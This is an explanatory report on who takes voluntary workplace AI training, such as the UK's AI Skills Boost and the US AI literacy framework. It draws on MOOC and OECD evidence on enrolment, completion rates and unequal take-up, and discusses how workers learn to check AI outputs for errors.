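# Who learns from voluntary AI training at work, and whether the skill of checking AI outputs concentrates in a few people

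## What are voluntary AI upskilling and oversight skill?

Voluntary AI upskilling is training that teaches workers to use AI in their current jobs and that they can skip without penalty. Employers, governments and AI companies offer it, mostly as free online courses. Oversight skill is the ability to tell when an AI output is wrong or unfit for use, and to correct it, reject it or refer it to someone who can decide what to do. The larger programmes include some instruction in checking outputs, but much more in working faster.

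Suppose a city council gives all its office staff an AI assistant that drafts letters and summarises case files. It also puts an optional course on the staff website, and some people take it. A few months later, the assistant drafts a letter giving a tenant 14 days to appeal a decision, when the council's rules allow 21. Someone who took the course might notice the error, but so might an experienced member of the housing office who didn't. If neither of them sees the draft, the letter goes out with the wrong deadline.

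Some organizations already give AI tools to far more people than one council does. In the UK government's January 2026 press release *Free AI training for all*, Barclays' chief technology officer said 100,000 of the bank's staff had access to AI. Barclays is a partner in the national training programme announced in the release.

### Voluntary, self-paced and required training

A self-paced course is an online course with no fixed class times, which people take alone and at any speed. Many are massive open online courses (MOOCs), which are open to anyone and usually free to enter. A self-paced course can still be compulsory, as many workplace modules on data protection and fire safety are, and many optional workshops run at fixed times.

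Training is employer-required when skipping it carries a penalty, such as losing access to the AI tool or failing probation. Legal duties can also push employers to require training. There is a wide middle ground between required and voluntary training. A course may be officially optional while a manager urges everyone to take it, announces each team's completion figures at the monthly meeting and looks for the certificate when deciding promotions. Few junior staff would call that a free choice. This pressure matters when interpreting evidence because it brings in people who would rather not attend, as well as the keen ones who would respond to an open invitation.

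Official figures seldom separate voluntary training from training that employers expect. The UK programme's count of completed courses covers members of the public, customers of the partner companies and the partners' own employees. According to *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), it also includes courses from One Big Thing, a yearly training drive in the civil service. Some of those learners chose freely, and others probably took a course because their manager expected it. Nobody outside the programme can tell how many were in each group, because the department, citing commercial sensitivity, publishes no breakdown by partner or course.

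### What is on offer in 2026

AI Skills Boost is a partnership between the UK government and industry that aims to train 10 million workers, nearly a third of the workforce, in AI skills by 2030. The government wants at least 2 million of them to come from small and medium-sized firms. According to the DSIT explainer, the partnership is meant to help workers adapt, direct support to the groups that most need it and spread the use of AI through the economy. Eleven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, supplied the first courses. The National Health Service and the association that represents local councils joined in January 2026.

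Any adult in the UK can take the programme's foundation courses for free. The courses teach people to use simple AI tools to draft text, create content and complete administrative tasks. The shortest take less than 20 minutes, and McCann (2026), in *UK Launches Free AI Training to Prepare 10 Million Workers*, put the longest at nine hours. McCann also described all the courses as free, which is true of the foundation courses but not of the whole catalogue on the AI Skills Hub, the government website that lists them. Patel (2026), in *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'*, reported that the education newspaper FE Week checked the list of more than 590 courses and found that about 60 per cent carried a fee, but that Microsoft, Google and Amazon charged for only four of their 137 courses.

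People who finish a suitable foundation course receive a virtual badge. To qualify, the course must cover the six skills that Skills England, the government's skills agency, sets out in its *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026). Four concern operating the tools: writing clear instructions, using AI for routine tasks, using simple automation software and adjusting a tool's settings. Another is understanding the risks of AI, which the agency connects with deciding when to rely on a tool and when to use one's own judgement. The remaining skill, "analysing information using AI tools", includes checking outputs for accuracy and spotting errors, along with recognising patterns and trends. If a 20-minute course gave each skill equal time, analysis and checking together would get a little over three minutes, which is long enough to warn people that AI makes mistakes but seems too short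 for them to practise finding those mistakes.

By January 2026 the programme had recorded 1,001,147 completions. This figure counts courses, not people, so someone who finished five short modules is counted five times. It also covers every level, from a first introduction to advanced training in machine learning engineering. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (Kendall, 2026), the technology secretary put the figure at 1.7 million courses "delivered" as of April. It is unclear how many people took them. A member of Parliament asked for that number in May, but the minister's reply, in *Artificial Intelligence* (UK Parliament, 2026), gave only the number of registered learners on the AI Skills Hub, which was 65,965 at 24 April. That would be about 26 courses for every registered learner, so most of the courses must have run elsewhere, on the partners' own platforms or inside their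 own firms.

In 2020 the Department for Education opened a website of free digital and numeracy courses, the "skills toolkit", and published take-up figures that counted web hits as registrations. Patel recalls that some of its "completions" were three-minute visits. Nothing suggests that AI Skills Boost counts in the same way, but it has so far published a number of courses rather than a number of workers. This affects what the government can claim for the programme, because DSIT's estimate that it could add more than £7.5 billion a year to the economy assumes that each of 10 million trained workers produces 1 per cent more. The department calls the estimate highly uncertain.

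The United States has taken a looser approach. In February 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued an AI literacy framework, which it describes as voluntary guidance, for the state agencies, colleges and employers that design training. The framework has no enrolment target or badge. It defines AI literacy as a basic set of competencies for using and evaluating AI responsibly, and focuses mainly on generative AI (tools that produce content such as text and images). It covers five areas: understanding how AI works, exploring its uses, directing it well, evaluating its outputs and using it responsibly.

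The U.S. Department of Labor's framework covers evaluation more fully than the British benchmark does. The department wants workers to compare outputs with trusted sources, look for missing steps and faulty assumptions, and judge whether the result is complete and serves the purpose of the task. The framework's area on how AI works includes the fact that AI can produce confident but incorrect answers, and its area on responsible use includes applying more scrutiny where the stakes are higher. Since the framework is guidance, how much of this a worker is taught depends on whoever builds the course.

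AI companies also teach the public directly. OpenAI runs OpenAI Academy, a free site with videos and live sessions on using its tools. Anthropic's free course *AI Fluency* is built on four competencies, including "discernment", or judging the quality of AI output. *Learn AI and digital skills offline and for free* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google opened a free hub for Africa with more than 15 of its training programmes, for people with cheap phones and limited data. Microsoft's UK chief executive said in January that the company had trained more than 1.5 million people in AI in the UK. That is more than the number of completed courses the whole national programme had counted at the time, presumably because Microsoft started earlier or defined "trained" more loosely.

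Going by the headings, checking outputs is part of one of the six skills in the British benchmark, one of the five areas in the American framework and one of the four competencies in Anthropic's course. Headings are a rough guide to teaching time and a poor guide to what people learn. They do show that the designers regard checking as a basic skill, though most of the teaching is about using AI.

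### The parts of oversight skill

Before the council can stop the letter with the wrong deadline, someone has to notice that something may be off. An experienced housing officer might feel that 14 days is short without being able to say why. Often the warning sign is a number, and a worker's general education matters a lot in spotting it. The foreword to Policy Connect's *Count on It* (2026), a British report on numeracy and AI, argues that recognising when an output doesn't look right depends on numeracy. The report found that only a quarter of people think good numeracy is necessary for using AI tools.

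To verify a suspected error, the officer must know that the council has a written appeals policy, where to find it and which version is in force. Asking the same assistant "are you sure?" is a weak check because it may repeat the error or abandon a correct answer. Someone who is good at noticing possible errors but poor at verifying them may send the letter despite their doubts.

An officer has to judge how much to rely on the tool before looking for any particular error. Checking every line would take up whatever time the assistant had saved. The skill lies in knowing that the tool is usually fine for tone and layout but untrustworthy on deadlines, and in checking its output accordingly. Overreliance means accepting AI outputs that one should have rejected. One source of it is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence. People can also make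 the opposite mistake and reject good outputs, so a training course that only makes everyone suspicious does not teach oversight.

Last, the officer needs the standing to object. If a supervisor wants the queue cleared by five, a junior clerk who has found the mistake may let it pass. A course can teach people how to raise a concern, but only the employer can give them the authority to hold up a letter and protect them when they do. The U.S. Department of Labor says workers remain responsible for the decisions and outputs they produce with AI, but a clerk who isn't allowed to slow down can do little to meet that responsibility. Learning News, a trade outlet for corporate trainers, similarly says of the UK's public courses that employers still have to decide where a role requires human judgement and who is accountable for the output.

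### AI literacy and domain expertise

Voluntary AI upskilling and oversight skill both draw on AI literacy and domain expertise. AI literacy is knowledge of what AI systems do, where they fail and how to use them. Researchers measure it through self-ratings or tests, which can give different results. Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of the work, such as radiology, tax law or council housing.

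AI literacy helps a person decide where to look for errors, while domain expertise gives them the right answer to compare with the output. A new recruit with an AI badge may know that language models invent plausible details and so think to check the date. An experienced employee may never have heard of this failing but see at once that the date is wrong. An online course of an hour or two can plausibly improve AI literacy, but it can do almost nothing for domain expertise, which people acquire over years in the job.

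The American framework acknowledges the dependence by advising trainers to stress that AI is more valuable to workers who bring subject knowledge to it, and to use examples from the learner's own industry. *AI skills at work* (Slater, 2026) describes a British employer that went further and built its training around the AI system its staff were about to use for complex regulatory submissions. The staff learned on real projects and practised interpreting and validating the outputs. This training differs so much from a general course on drafting emails that evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

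### From the offer to the job

An optional course can improve oversight at work only if several things happen in order. People must hear of the course, be able to take it, enrol and finish. The course must make them better at checking AI outputs, and they must then use that skill on real outputs when work is busy.

Losses at each step compound. For example, a firm might offer a course to 1,000 employees, of whom 400 enrol, 100 finish, 50 learn to check AI outputs better and 30 do so in their daily work. The course would then have changed the behaviour of 3 per cent of the staff. Actual proportions vary widely, though low completion rates are a common problem in open online courses. A completion rate is the share of a stated group that reaches a passing grade, and the group might be everyone who registered, opened the course or paid. The 3 per cent also doesn't measure how many good checkers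 the firm has, because some employees could check well without any course.

Few published figures cover the later steps in this chain. The British government reports that every adult may take a foundation course and how many people have registered on the Hub. When a member of the House of Lords asked what proportion of users came from digitally excluded groups, the reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave the number of registered learners but no proportion. The government plans to evaluate the programme using platform data, surveys on whether skills have improved, and measures of productivity. Surveys can establish that people feel more capable, but finding out whether they catch more errors requires a test that contains errors.

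The missing proportion matters because the least prepared workers can drop out at any step. "Least prepared" can mean having little schooling, weak digital skills or no experience of AI, and these describe different groups. For example, a retired teacher back at work part-time may have a degree but not know what a chatbot is, while a warehouse worker who left school at 16 may use one every evening.

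The people who reach the end of the chain will also differ from those who never started, and some of the differences will come from who enrols and who finishes rather than from the course. This is called selection. For example, members of an office running club run five kilometres faster than their colleagues partly because many were already runners when they joined, and those who hated the first session stopped coming. Comparing members with non-members will therefore overstate how much the club improved their fitness.

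Similarly, employees who finish an AI course may catch more errors than their colleagues because they were already careful readers. Testing them before and after the course helps, although people can also improve over those months by using the tool. A lottery is better because if 200 people apply for 100 places, the winners and losers should be alike except for the course. Even then, the result applies to people who sign up, and it gives little evidence about colleagues who would never have applied.

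Who volunteers also affects how evenly the skill is spread, even when the course works well. A good course widens the gap between employees if the volunteers are already the best at checking AI outputs, and narrows it if they are mostly people who know they struggle.

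## Who signs up for voluntary online courses?

People with more schooling, higher pay and stronger reading skills are the most likely to take optional training, even when courses are free and online. The best evidence predates the current AI courses and comes from the open courses that universities launched in the early 2010s and from surveys of job-related training, so it indicates who tends to take optional courses in general.

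### The Harvard and MIT courses

Harvard and MIT launched edX, a website for free university courses, in 2012, and their presidents wrote of its power to democratise education. In *Democratizing Education?*, Hansen and Reich (2015) tested that hope with records from 68 courses the two universities ran on the site between 2012 and 2014. More than a million people worldwide took part, which Hansen and Reich defined as opening the course material, not just registering.

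The records did not include incomes, so Hansen and Reich used the mailing addresses that many users had given to place American participants in census block groups, neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people for which median income and average schooling are known. They did this for 164,198 people aged 13 to 69, or 57 per cent of the US participants in that age range, and compared their neighbourhoods with those of the US population. The participants' neighbourhoods had a median household income of $69,641 on average, about $12,000 above the national figure. For participants aged 13 to 17, the difference was about $23,000.

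Hansen and Reich also reported odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of taking part by another's. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a one-in-five chance gives odds of 1 to 4. An extra $20,000 of neighbourhood income went with an odds ratio of 1.27, or 27 per cent higher odds of taking part. Each extra year of average schooling in the neighbourhood went with 69 per cent higher odds.

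When an event is rare, a percentage change in its odds is almost the same as the percentage change in its chance. The sample held about 7 in every 10,000 Americans of the relevant ages, and 69 per cent higher odds would raise that to about 12 in 10,000. When an event is common, its chance changes by a smaller percentage than its odds. At a firm where 40 per cent of staff take a course, 69 per cent higher odds would raise that share to 53 per cent.

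Participation rose with neighbourhood schooling over most of the range, so the gap wasn't limited to the least educated neighbourhoods. By Hansen and Reich's estimates, people's odds of participating were about 20 times as high in neighbourhoods averaging 18 years of schooling as in those averaging 11, and about eight times as high as in those averaging 14, which is close to the national mean.

Neighbourhood figures can mislead, because the person who enrols might be the poorest on a rich street. Hansen and Reich's only measure of participants' own families was their parents' education, which they used for 13- to 17-year-olds who answered a survey. It predicted participation more strongly than either neighbourhood measure. They also worried that poorer users might be less willing to give an address. Using approximate locations from internet connections, they found that people without a usable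 address lived in slightly richer places, if anything, though teenagers without one lived in poorer places.

*Differences in Online Course Usage and IP Geolocation Bias*, an MIT master's thesis (Ganelin, 2019), later found the same pattern among nearly all American edX users. Ganelin located users by their internet connections. This method makes larger errors for people in poorer areas, and Ganelin showed that it understates the gap between prosperous and distressed places.

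### Background mattered less after enrolment

Among adults, Hansen and Reich found that neighbourhood income and schooling were linked more strongly to taking part in a course than to earning a certificate. An increase of one standard deviation in neighbourhood income (about $30,500) went with an odds ratio of 1.44 for taking part, but only 1.06 for earning a certificate among those who took part. For an increase of one standard deviation in neighbourhood schooling (about 1.27 years), the ratios were 1.95 and 1.07.

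These figures cover people aged 13 to 69, but only about 4 per cent of the enrolments used for the certificate figures came from people under 18. About 6.6 per cent of enrolments led to a certificate, and an odds ratio of 1.07 would raise that to about 7 per cent. The difference is statistically significant because the sample is huge, but it is too small for most course organisers to notice.

Certificate holders were still an unequal group because they came from an unequal pool. When both outcomes are rare, multiplying the two ratios approximates the overall gap fairly well. For schooling, 1.95 times 1.07 is about 2.1, so nearly all of the inequality among certificate holders was already there when they opened the course.

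The most likely reason for the contrast is selection. Someone who starts an online university course in a neighbourhood where almost nobody takes them is probably unusually keen, and keenness helps people finish. If so, an employer can infer little from the small certificate gap about how reluctant staff would do if pushed to enrol. Neighbourhood is also a crude measure of an adult's circumstances, but that would shrink the measured enrolment gap too, so it is unlikely to explain the contrast by itself.

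Among 13- to 17-year-olds, background also predicted who earned a certificate after enrolling. Each standard deviation increase in neighbourhood schooling was associated with 32 per cent higher odds of earning one. Teenagers with a parent who had a bachelor's degree had about 1.75 times the odds of similar teenagers in the same course whose parents had less schooling. Workplace training is for adults, so the weaker associations among adults are a better guide to it.

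### Rising tide or closing gaps

Hansen and Reich sketched two ways a new technology might affect richer and poorer students. Both groups improve in each scenario, but poorer students improve more under "closing gaps", which narrows the gap between them, while richer students improve more under "rising tide", which widens it.

A group's average gain depends on how many of its members take part and how much each participant learns. Suppose 40 of a firm's 100 graduates and 20 of its 100 non-graduates take a course on checking AI outputs, and each participant gains 10 points on a test. The graduates' average rises by 4 points and the non-graduates' by 2, so the gap widens even though the course worked equally well for both. The non-graduates who enrolled would have to gain 20 points each to keep the gap from widening.

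Hansen and Reich thought their findings fitted the rising tide better. However, they had measured enrolment and certificates but not learning, and they said the effect on inequality needed further research. They also gave the children's television programme *Sesame Street* as a counterexample. Early research found that better-off children watched more of it and learned at least as much from it, but a later study found that it had narrowed the gap in school readiness.

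### Job-related training in richer countries

The fullest recent figures on adult training come from the Survey of Adult Skills, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The survey tests literacy, numeracy and problem-solving and also asks about training. Its latest round covered 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023. The OECD's *Who is missing out?* (2025) reports that the share of adults who took job-related training was, on average, 35 percentage points higher among those with a degree or similar qualification than among those who had not finished upper secondary school. In 20 of the 31 places, at least half of the more educated group had trained in the past year. In the least educated group, the rate passed 30 per cent only in Estonia, Norway and Sweden.

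The table gives the average share of adults aged 25 to 65 who had taken job-related training in the previous 12 months, as reported by the OECD.

| Groups compared | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Highest and lowest literacy levels | 61% | 23% |
| Top and bottom quarter of earners | 58% | 34% |
| Aged 25–34 and aged 55–65 | 51% | 26% |
| A parent with a degree, and neither parent finished upper secondary school | 52% | 28% |
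| Full-time and part-time workers | 48% | 40% |

These characteristics overlap, since well-paid people tend to be well educated and to read well. When the OECD held age, sex, parents' schooling, education and pay constant, type of job was the strongest remaining predictor of training. People in elementary occupations, such as cleaners and kitchen assistants, were still about 22 percentage points less likely to train than people in skilled occupations.

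The survey covers both compulsory and voluntary training. Lassébie, Navarro-Palau and Tusz, in a 2026 OECD chapter using the same survey, found that health and safety was the most common training topic. Health and safety and other often mandatory subjects make up much of the training that workers in elementary jobs receive. The gap in voluntary training is therefore probably wider than the published figures show.

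The 2025 figures are not broken down by contract type or firm size, and the evidence on both is thinner. Older OECD work found that temporary, part-time and own-account workers have more difficulty getting training than permanent full-time employees, but that a larger share of them are willing to train. Small and medium-sized firms often lack money for training, know less about what is available and are worse at identifying the skills they need, according to Lassébie and colleagues. In Latvia, people working in small businesses were among those still facing barriers in the 2023 survey, according to The Baltic Times' *Adult education in Latvia is becoming more accessible* (2025).

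The gap by education has narrowed by about 8 percentage points since the previous round, which most countries held around 2012. In most cases it narrowed because highly educated people were training less. The OECD also changed how it measured short courses between the rounds, which makes the comparison less reliable.

### The reasons people give

About half of adults neither trained nor wanted to. The OECD's *Why is participation not more common?*, also from 2025, covers job-related courses that don't lead to a formal qualification. On average, 60 per cent of adults had taken none in the past year, including 11 per cent of all adults who had wanted to. Another 13 per cent had trained and wanted more, so about 24 per cent had met some obstacle to training they wanted.

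The survey asked only this 24 per cent what had stopped them. Nearly half named lack of time, 29 per cent because of work and 18 per cent because of family, according to the OECD's *Helping adults overcome barriers to training*. Cost was the main reason for 13 per cent, an inconvenient time or place for 9 per cent and lack of employer support for 5 per cent.

Out of every 100 adults, cost was the main obstacle to training for about 3, and an inconvenient time or place for about 2. A free, self-paced course removes both obstacles, but it doesn't solve lack of time, which was the main obstacle for about 11. It also wouldn't obviously help the 49 who neither trained nor wanted to. Some of them may not need training, while others may not know what they would gain from it. The survey doesn't separate these two groups, so it can't show how many people see no need to train.

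Counting stated barriers can also be a misleading way to judge who needs help. Thirty per cent of adults with a degree or similar qualification reported a barrier, compared with 15 per cent of those who had not finished upper secondary school. As the OECD points out, people have to want training before they can report that something stopped them. An employer that surveys its staff about obstacles to an AI course will hear mostly from people who were already interested.

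### Why the skilled train more

Employers account for much of the difference in job-related training. They contributed money to 65 per cent of the courses in the OECD data, and 74 per cent of courses took place during paid hours. Participation is also higher in countries where employers support more of the training. Occupation has a large effect, presumably in part because managers offer more courses to people in skilled jobs. Temporary workers are more willing to train than permanent staff but find it harder to get training, which also suggests that employers influence who gets trained.

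Employers can't be the whole explanation, though. Anyone with an internet connection could open a Harvard or MIT course without asking a manager, yet participation still rose steeply with the level of schooling in a person's neighbourhood. It rose more steeply among teenagers, most of whom had no employer to choose them for training. Parents may encourage and support teenagers much as a good manager would, so the comparison shows only that a gap can appear without unequal offers at work. A firm that opens an AI course to all its staff makes the offer equal, but some employees will still find it much easier than others to take an hour away from their work.

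Another explanation is that skilled workers train more because they expect to gain more. Lassébie and colleagues found that workers who had taken courses of this kind earned 6.2 per cent more than similar workers who hadn't. If expected gains drove participation, the wage difference should be largest in the jobs where people train most. It was large for managers, who train a lot. But it was also large for craft and trades workers, even though only 30 per cent of semi-skilled manual workers take part in job-related training. Professionals train often, but their wage difference was slightly smaller than that of most groups. This pattern counts against the explanation, though the wage difference tended to be larger for people with more education.

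Wage data can't settle the matter, because the survey observed each person only once and so could not compare their pay before and after a course. Employers may also pay for courses mainly for staff they already plan to promote. Lassébie and colleagues tried to account for differences in motivation by comparing trained workers with people who had wanted to train but were unexpectedly prevented, and they got similar results. Even so, workers decide whether to train based on what they expect to gain, which the survey did not measure. A warehouse worker, for example, might gain a lot from an AI course but have no reason to expect it.

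Bad experiences at school may put people off further study, and there is some indirect evidence for this. The OECD's *To what extent do adults participate in education and training?* covers all adult learning, not just the job-related kind. It reports that 74 per cent of graduates with high problem-solving skill had taken part in learning in the past year, compared with 42 per cent of graduates with the lowest skill. A qualification alone therefore doesn't bring people back to learning. The OECD suggests that people with weaker skills may be less confident in their ability to learn, and may also have less secure jobs with fewer chances to train. Some of the low scorers may have taken the test in a second language.

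The role of awareness is less clear. The OECD attributes low participation among low-skilled adults largely to lack of awareness and motivation, and its *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy* (2026) lists awareness alongside confidence, time, language and access, but neither gives a figure for awareness alone. An employer could get one by personally inviting a randomly chosen half of its staff and comparing enrolment in the two halves.

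The courses themselves may also put off people with less education. Meaney's Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Design of Inclusive Learning in Massive Open Online Courses* (2021), used the term "hegemonic design bias" for the pressures that lead producers to build courses for people who are already well educated. Comparing enrolment across existing courses is a poor test of this idea. Ganelin found that different edX courses drew learners from much the same parts of the United States, so subject seems to have made little difference, but Harvard or MIT had produced all of the courses. A course designed for people who left school at 16 might attract different people.

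Unequal access at work has the most support of these explanations, at least for job-related training as a whole. It explains less about who takes a free course open to everyone. Differences in confidence, awareness and available time probably matter more there, but no study described here compares them.

### Less advantaged learners who do enrol

Some evidence suggests that open courses don't mostly reward people who are already ahead. In Meaney's study of more than 260,000 people enrolled in entry-level open courses, learners without a degree were more likely to be high performers than those with one. Learners estimated to come from poorer backgrounds were no less likely to succeed than the rest. The level of the courses may explain these results, since beginners' courses demand less prior knowledge. Selection may also explain them, if people without degrees enrol only when they are strongly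 motivated, while graduates sign up out of curiosity and drop out.

Finishing a course may also do more for the careers of less advantaged learners in some places. Ganelin summarises a 2015 survey by Zhenghao and colleagues of people who had completed courses on Coursera, another large platform. Richer and better-educated people were generally more likely to say that a course had helped their careers. In developing countries, however, people with less education and lower social status reported more tangible benefits, such as a new job or a raise. The survey left out people who had not finished a course, and it relied on respondents' own accounts of the benefits. Such learners were also a small minority in their countries. In developing countries, users of one American university's open courses were far more likely than other people to hold a degree.

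## How many people finish, and what does a completion rate measure?

Most people who sign up for a free online course don't finish it. In the largest set of records, from Harvard and MIT, about 3 per cent of those who opened a course in 2017–18 passed it, compared with 46 per cent of those who had paid for a certificate. Published completion rates for AI courses range from about 16 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Much of that variation depends on who counts as having started, how long the course is and what people lose by quitting.

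### Six years of Harvard and MIT courses

*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) covers every course Harvard and MIT ran on edX up to May 2018. There were 565 runs of 261 courses, with 12.67 million registrations by 5.63 million people. In the average run, 52 per cent of those who registered never opened the course. The rest counted as participants, and those who reached a passing grade counted as finishers. Someone who opened two courses counts as two participants.

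| Year | All participants | Said they intended to finish | Paid for a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 4.96% | 11.51% | 44.23% |
| 2014–15 | 5.91% | 17.74% | 50.17% |
| 2015–16 | 4.13% | 16.44% | 49.73% |
| 2016–17 | 3.98% | 16.13% | 56.43% |
| 2017–18 | 3.13% | 15.42% | 46.02% |

The second and third groups overlap, and the second includes only people who answered a survey. Neither group's rate rose much over the period, and the rate for all participants fell. Subtracting the payers shows that the fall was among participants who hadn't paid, whose completion rate dropped from 4.7 per cent in 2013–14 to 1.0 per cent in 2017–18. By then, payers made up 5 per cent of participants but 70 per cent of those who finished. Anyone who passed an early course could earn a certificate, but later learners usually had to pay for one, which probably gave those who didn't pay less reason to do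 the graded work.

Few people came back for another course. Of those who first registered in 2012–13, 38 per cent registered again the following year. Of those who started in 2016–17, about 10 per cent did, based on the counts in the article's supplement, though the article's text gives the figure as 7 per cent. Low return rates would be a particular problem for AI training because the tools change quickly. A worker who took one course two years ago may have learned to look for errors that newer tools seldom make.

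In Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente's counts, countries in the top category of the United Nations' Human Development Index accounted for about 62 per cent of the growth in registrations between 2012–13 and the peak in 2015–16. This supports a weaker claim than the one they made, which was that nearly all the growth came from the world's most affluent countries. In 2017–18, countries in the top category supplied 56 per cent of registrations and 69 per cent of certificates, while those in the lowest category supplied 3 per cent of registrations and 1 per cent of certificates.

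### One course, several completion rates

A completion rate can vary widely depending on which students are counted. *MOOC Completion and Retention in the Context of Student Intent* (Reich, 2014) reports figures for Health and Society, a Harvard course that ran from November 2013 to February 2014. Of the 34,775 people who registered, 3,321 earned a certificate, which gives a completion rate of 10 per cent. The rate is 17 per cent among the 19,947 people who did anything on the course site, and 36 per cent among the 9,190 who scored above zero on the graded work.

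All of these rates count the same 3,321 people as finishing. The last rate is the highest because it leaves out nearly three-quarters of those who registered, including most of the people who gave up. It might still be the right one for a teacher who wants to know whether the later assignments are too hard. An employer that wants its staff to check AI outputs needs a rate based on the whole workforce, which none of these is, because people who ignored the course will handle AI outputs too.

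### People who never meant to finish

Defenders of open courses argue that low completion rates are misleading because many people never intend to finish. Koller and Ng, who founded Coursera, made this argument early with their colleagues in *Retention and Intention in Massive Open Online Courses* (2013). Signing up was free and was often the only way to look inside a course, so people enrolled out of curiosity, to compare courses, or to save a course for later. They compared this to borrowing a library book and reading only a few chapters, which nobody calls a failure. About twice as many Coursera learners watched at least 90 per cent of the lectures as earned a certificate. A course designer writing in EdSurge (2018) described learners who finished two modules, shared what they had learned with their team and then felt guilty about stopping.

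Reich tested the argument with a survey at the start of nine Harvard courses in 2013–14. It asked people whether they planned to browse, do some of the activities or earn a certificate, or were undecided. Of the 79,525 who answered, 56 per cent planned to earn a certificate. In a later Education Week article, Reich pooled the answers and found that 19.5 per cent of this group earned one, compared with 5.4 per cent of the other respondents. Intention predicted completion better than age, education or any other background characteristic in the data.

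Intention matters, as the defenders say, but it explains only part of the shortfall. Four out of five people who planned to earn a certificate didn't get one, and they made up just over half of all the respondents who left without one. Across the nine courses, the share of people who earned the certificate they had planned to get ranged from 9 per cent in a course on ancient Greek heroes to 36 per cent in Health and Society.

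These figures are probably too high. Only 27 per cent of registrants answered the survey, and about 13 per cent of those who answered earned a certificate, compared with about 2 per cent of those who skipped it. Some of the people who skipped it must also have meant to finish, and they presumably did so less often than those who answered.

Even someone who planned to finish may stop because they have already learned what they came for. Half of those who intended to earn a certificate had left by the time 35 per cent of the course had passed, and the records don't show why. A lack of perseverance seems to be part of the reason. Wang and Baker found in *Grit and Intention* that grit predicted completion about as strongly as intention did, and independently of it. Reich surveyed people at the end of the courses, but few replied, and most of those who did were satisfied learners who had stayed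 for months.

Taking only the lessons you need works well when you know which ones those are. An accountant who wants to learn one spreadsheet function can find the right video and leave. This is a less convincing reason to leave a course on using AI early, because a worker who doesn't know that a chatbot can invent a plausible date has no reason to look for the lesson about it, and may well feel satisfied and stop after learning to draft emails.

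### Do fees make people finish?

People who expect to finish a course have the most reason to pay for it, so the large gap in completion between payers and everyone else doesn't by itself show that charging would raise completion. Suppose 1,000 people open a course and 50 are determined to finish, of whom 40 will succeed whatever a certificate costs. If only those 50 buy the certificate, payers will have a completion rate of 80 per cent even though paying changed nobody's behaviour.

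Coursera's first course with a paid, identity-checked certificate, on nutrition, shows how much of the gap can come from selection. Seventy-four per cent of payers finished, compared with 9 per cent of the others. Koller and colleagues also looked only at learners who, a month into the course, said they strongly intended to finish. Among them, 96 per cent of payers and 84 per cent of the others did. Comparing people with similar intentions cut the gap from 65 percentage points to 12. The remaining 12 points could come from the fee, the certificate or differences in commitment that the survey missed.

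Removing the fee is another way to test its effect. Littenberg-Tobias, Ruiperez Valiente and Reich (2020), in *Studying Learner Behavior in Online Courses With Free-Certificate Coupons*, studied online courses for teachers and school leaders. A certificate normally cost $49, but in two of the courses a donor covered the cost for anyone who asked. Thirteen per cent of registrants signed up for the free certificate, against 3 per cent for the paid one, and they were slightly more likely to pass (47 per cent against 41). For every 1,000 people who registered, about 63 earned a free certificate and about 14 earned a paid one. The free and paid certificates were offered in different courses, so some of the difference may be due to the courses.

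Their other case suggests the opposite. A set of four professional courses on quantum computing cost $3,900 but was free to IBM staff. The employees completed 50 per cent of the courses they signed up for, and the paying customers completed 77 per cent. Employees never opened a quarter of their courses. Excluding unopened courses in both groups, the rates were 68 per cent for employees and 85 per cent for paying customers. Only 32 IBM employees took part, and they were older and more likely to hold doctorates than the paying customers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of price. Even so, employers can expect some staff to accept a free place on an expensive course and never start it.

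Better-controlled studies find that paying has a small effect or none. Littenberg-Tobias and colleagues describe an experiment at a Dutch university that randomly gave students a free, discounted or full-price place on an extra tutorial. Attendance and grades did not differ significantly between the groups. *Effects of Payment on User Engagement in Online Courses* (2022) used data from more than 70 Coursera courses and followed the same learners over time, which helps separate the effect of paying from differences between people who pay and people who don't. It found that having paid raised engagement by 17 to 20 per cent, but only for a few weeks. Working towards a certificate raised it by 8 to 9 per cent until the learner had the grade they needed. The study measured engagement rather than completion, but effects of this size are far too small to explain why 46 per cent of Harvard and MIT's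 paying learners finished and 1 per cent of the others did.

### Completion in AI courses

The most prominent figures for AI courses are enrolment counts. *How Coursera is Adapting to AI-Driven Change* (Lewis, 2026) reported 5.4 million enrolments in Coursera's generative AI courses during 2025. *Coursera, Udemy complete merger to build AI-era skills giant* (Axios, 2026) reported that someone was by then enrolling every three seconds. In March 2026 Coursera published a comparison of completion rates by gender, defining the rate as the share of everyone enrolled who finished all the graded assessments. In the five countries with the most enrolments, women were 1.5 times as likely as men to complete a generative AI course. Coursera did not give the rates themselves in the announcement, so they could be 6 and 4 per cent or 60 and 40 per cent.

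Elements of AI, a free introductory course from the University of Helsinki, had enrolled 244,902 people across the European Union by 2021, and 15.9 per cent of them completed it, according to FCAI's *Elements of AI online course now available in 21 EU countries*. That rate is high for an open course, especially one that takes about 30 hours.

*From Early Participation to Later Completion* (Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) followed 876 people on a remote software internship in India who could also take self-paced courses. Of these, 416 enrolled in the introductory AI course and 225 finished it, which is 54 per cent of those who enrolled and 26 per cent of the whole group. A follow-on course in web development had a completion rate of 75 per cent, but nearly everyone who took it had already finished the AI course, so it mostly excluded people who were likely to quit. Many of those people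 could be identified early, because of the 438 interns who neither attended a live session nor answered a poll in the first week, only 21 finished any self-paced course.

University classes in AI literacy have much higher completion rates. In one American class, described in *From Understanding to Creation* (2026), 33 of 38 students passed, and *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) reports that 96.7 per cent completed a larger one. Students in these classes have a timetable and a teacher, and they earn credit towards a degree, which they would lose by quitting. A two-month Finnish-Estonian programme for women over 50 also had almost no dropouts, by the project's own account in the Central Baltic Programme's *FinEstAI Training Programme Achieves Exceptionally High Completion Rate*. None of these figures is a good guide to how many people will finish an optional course on a staff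 website.

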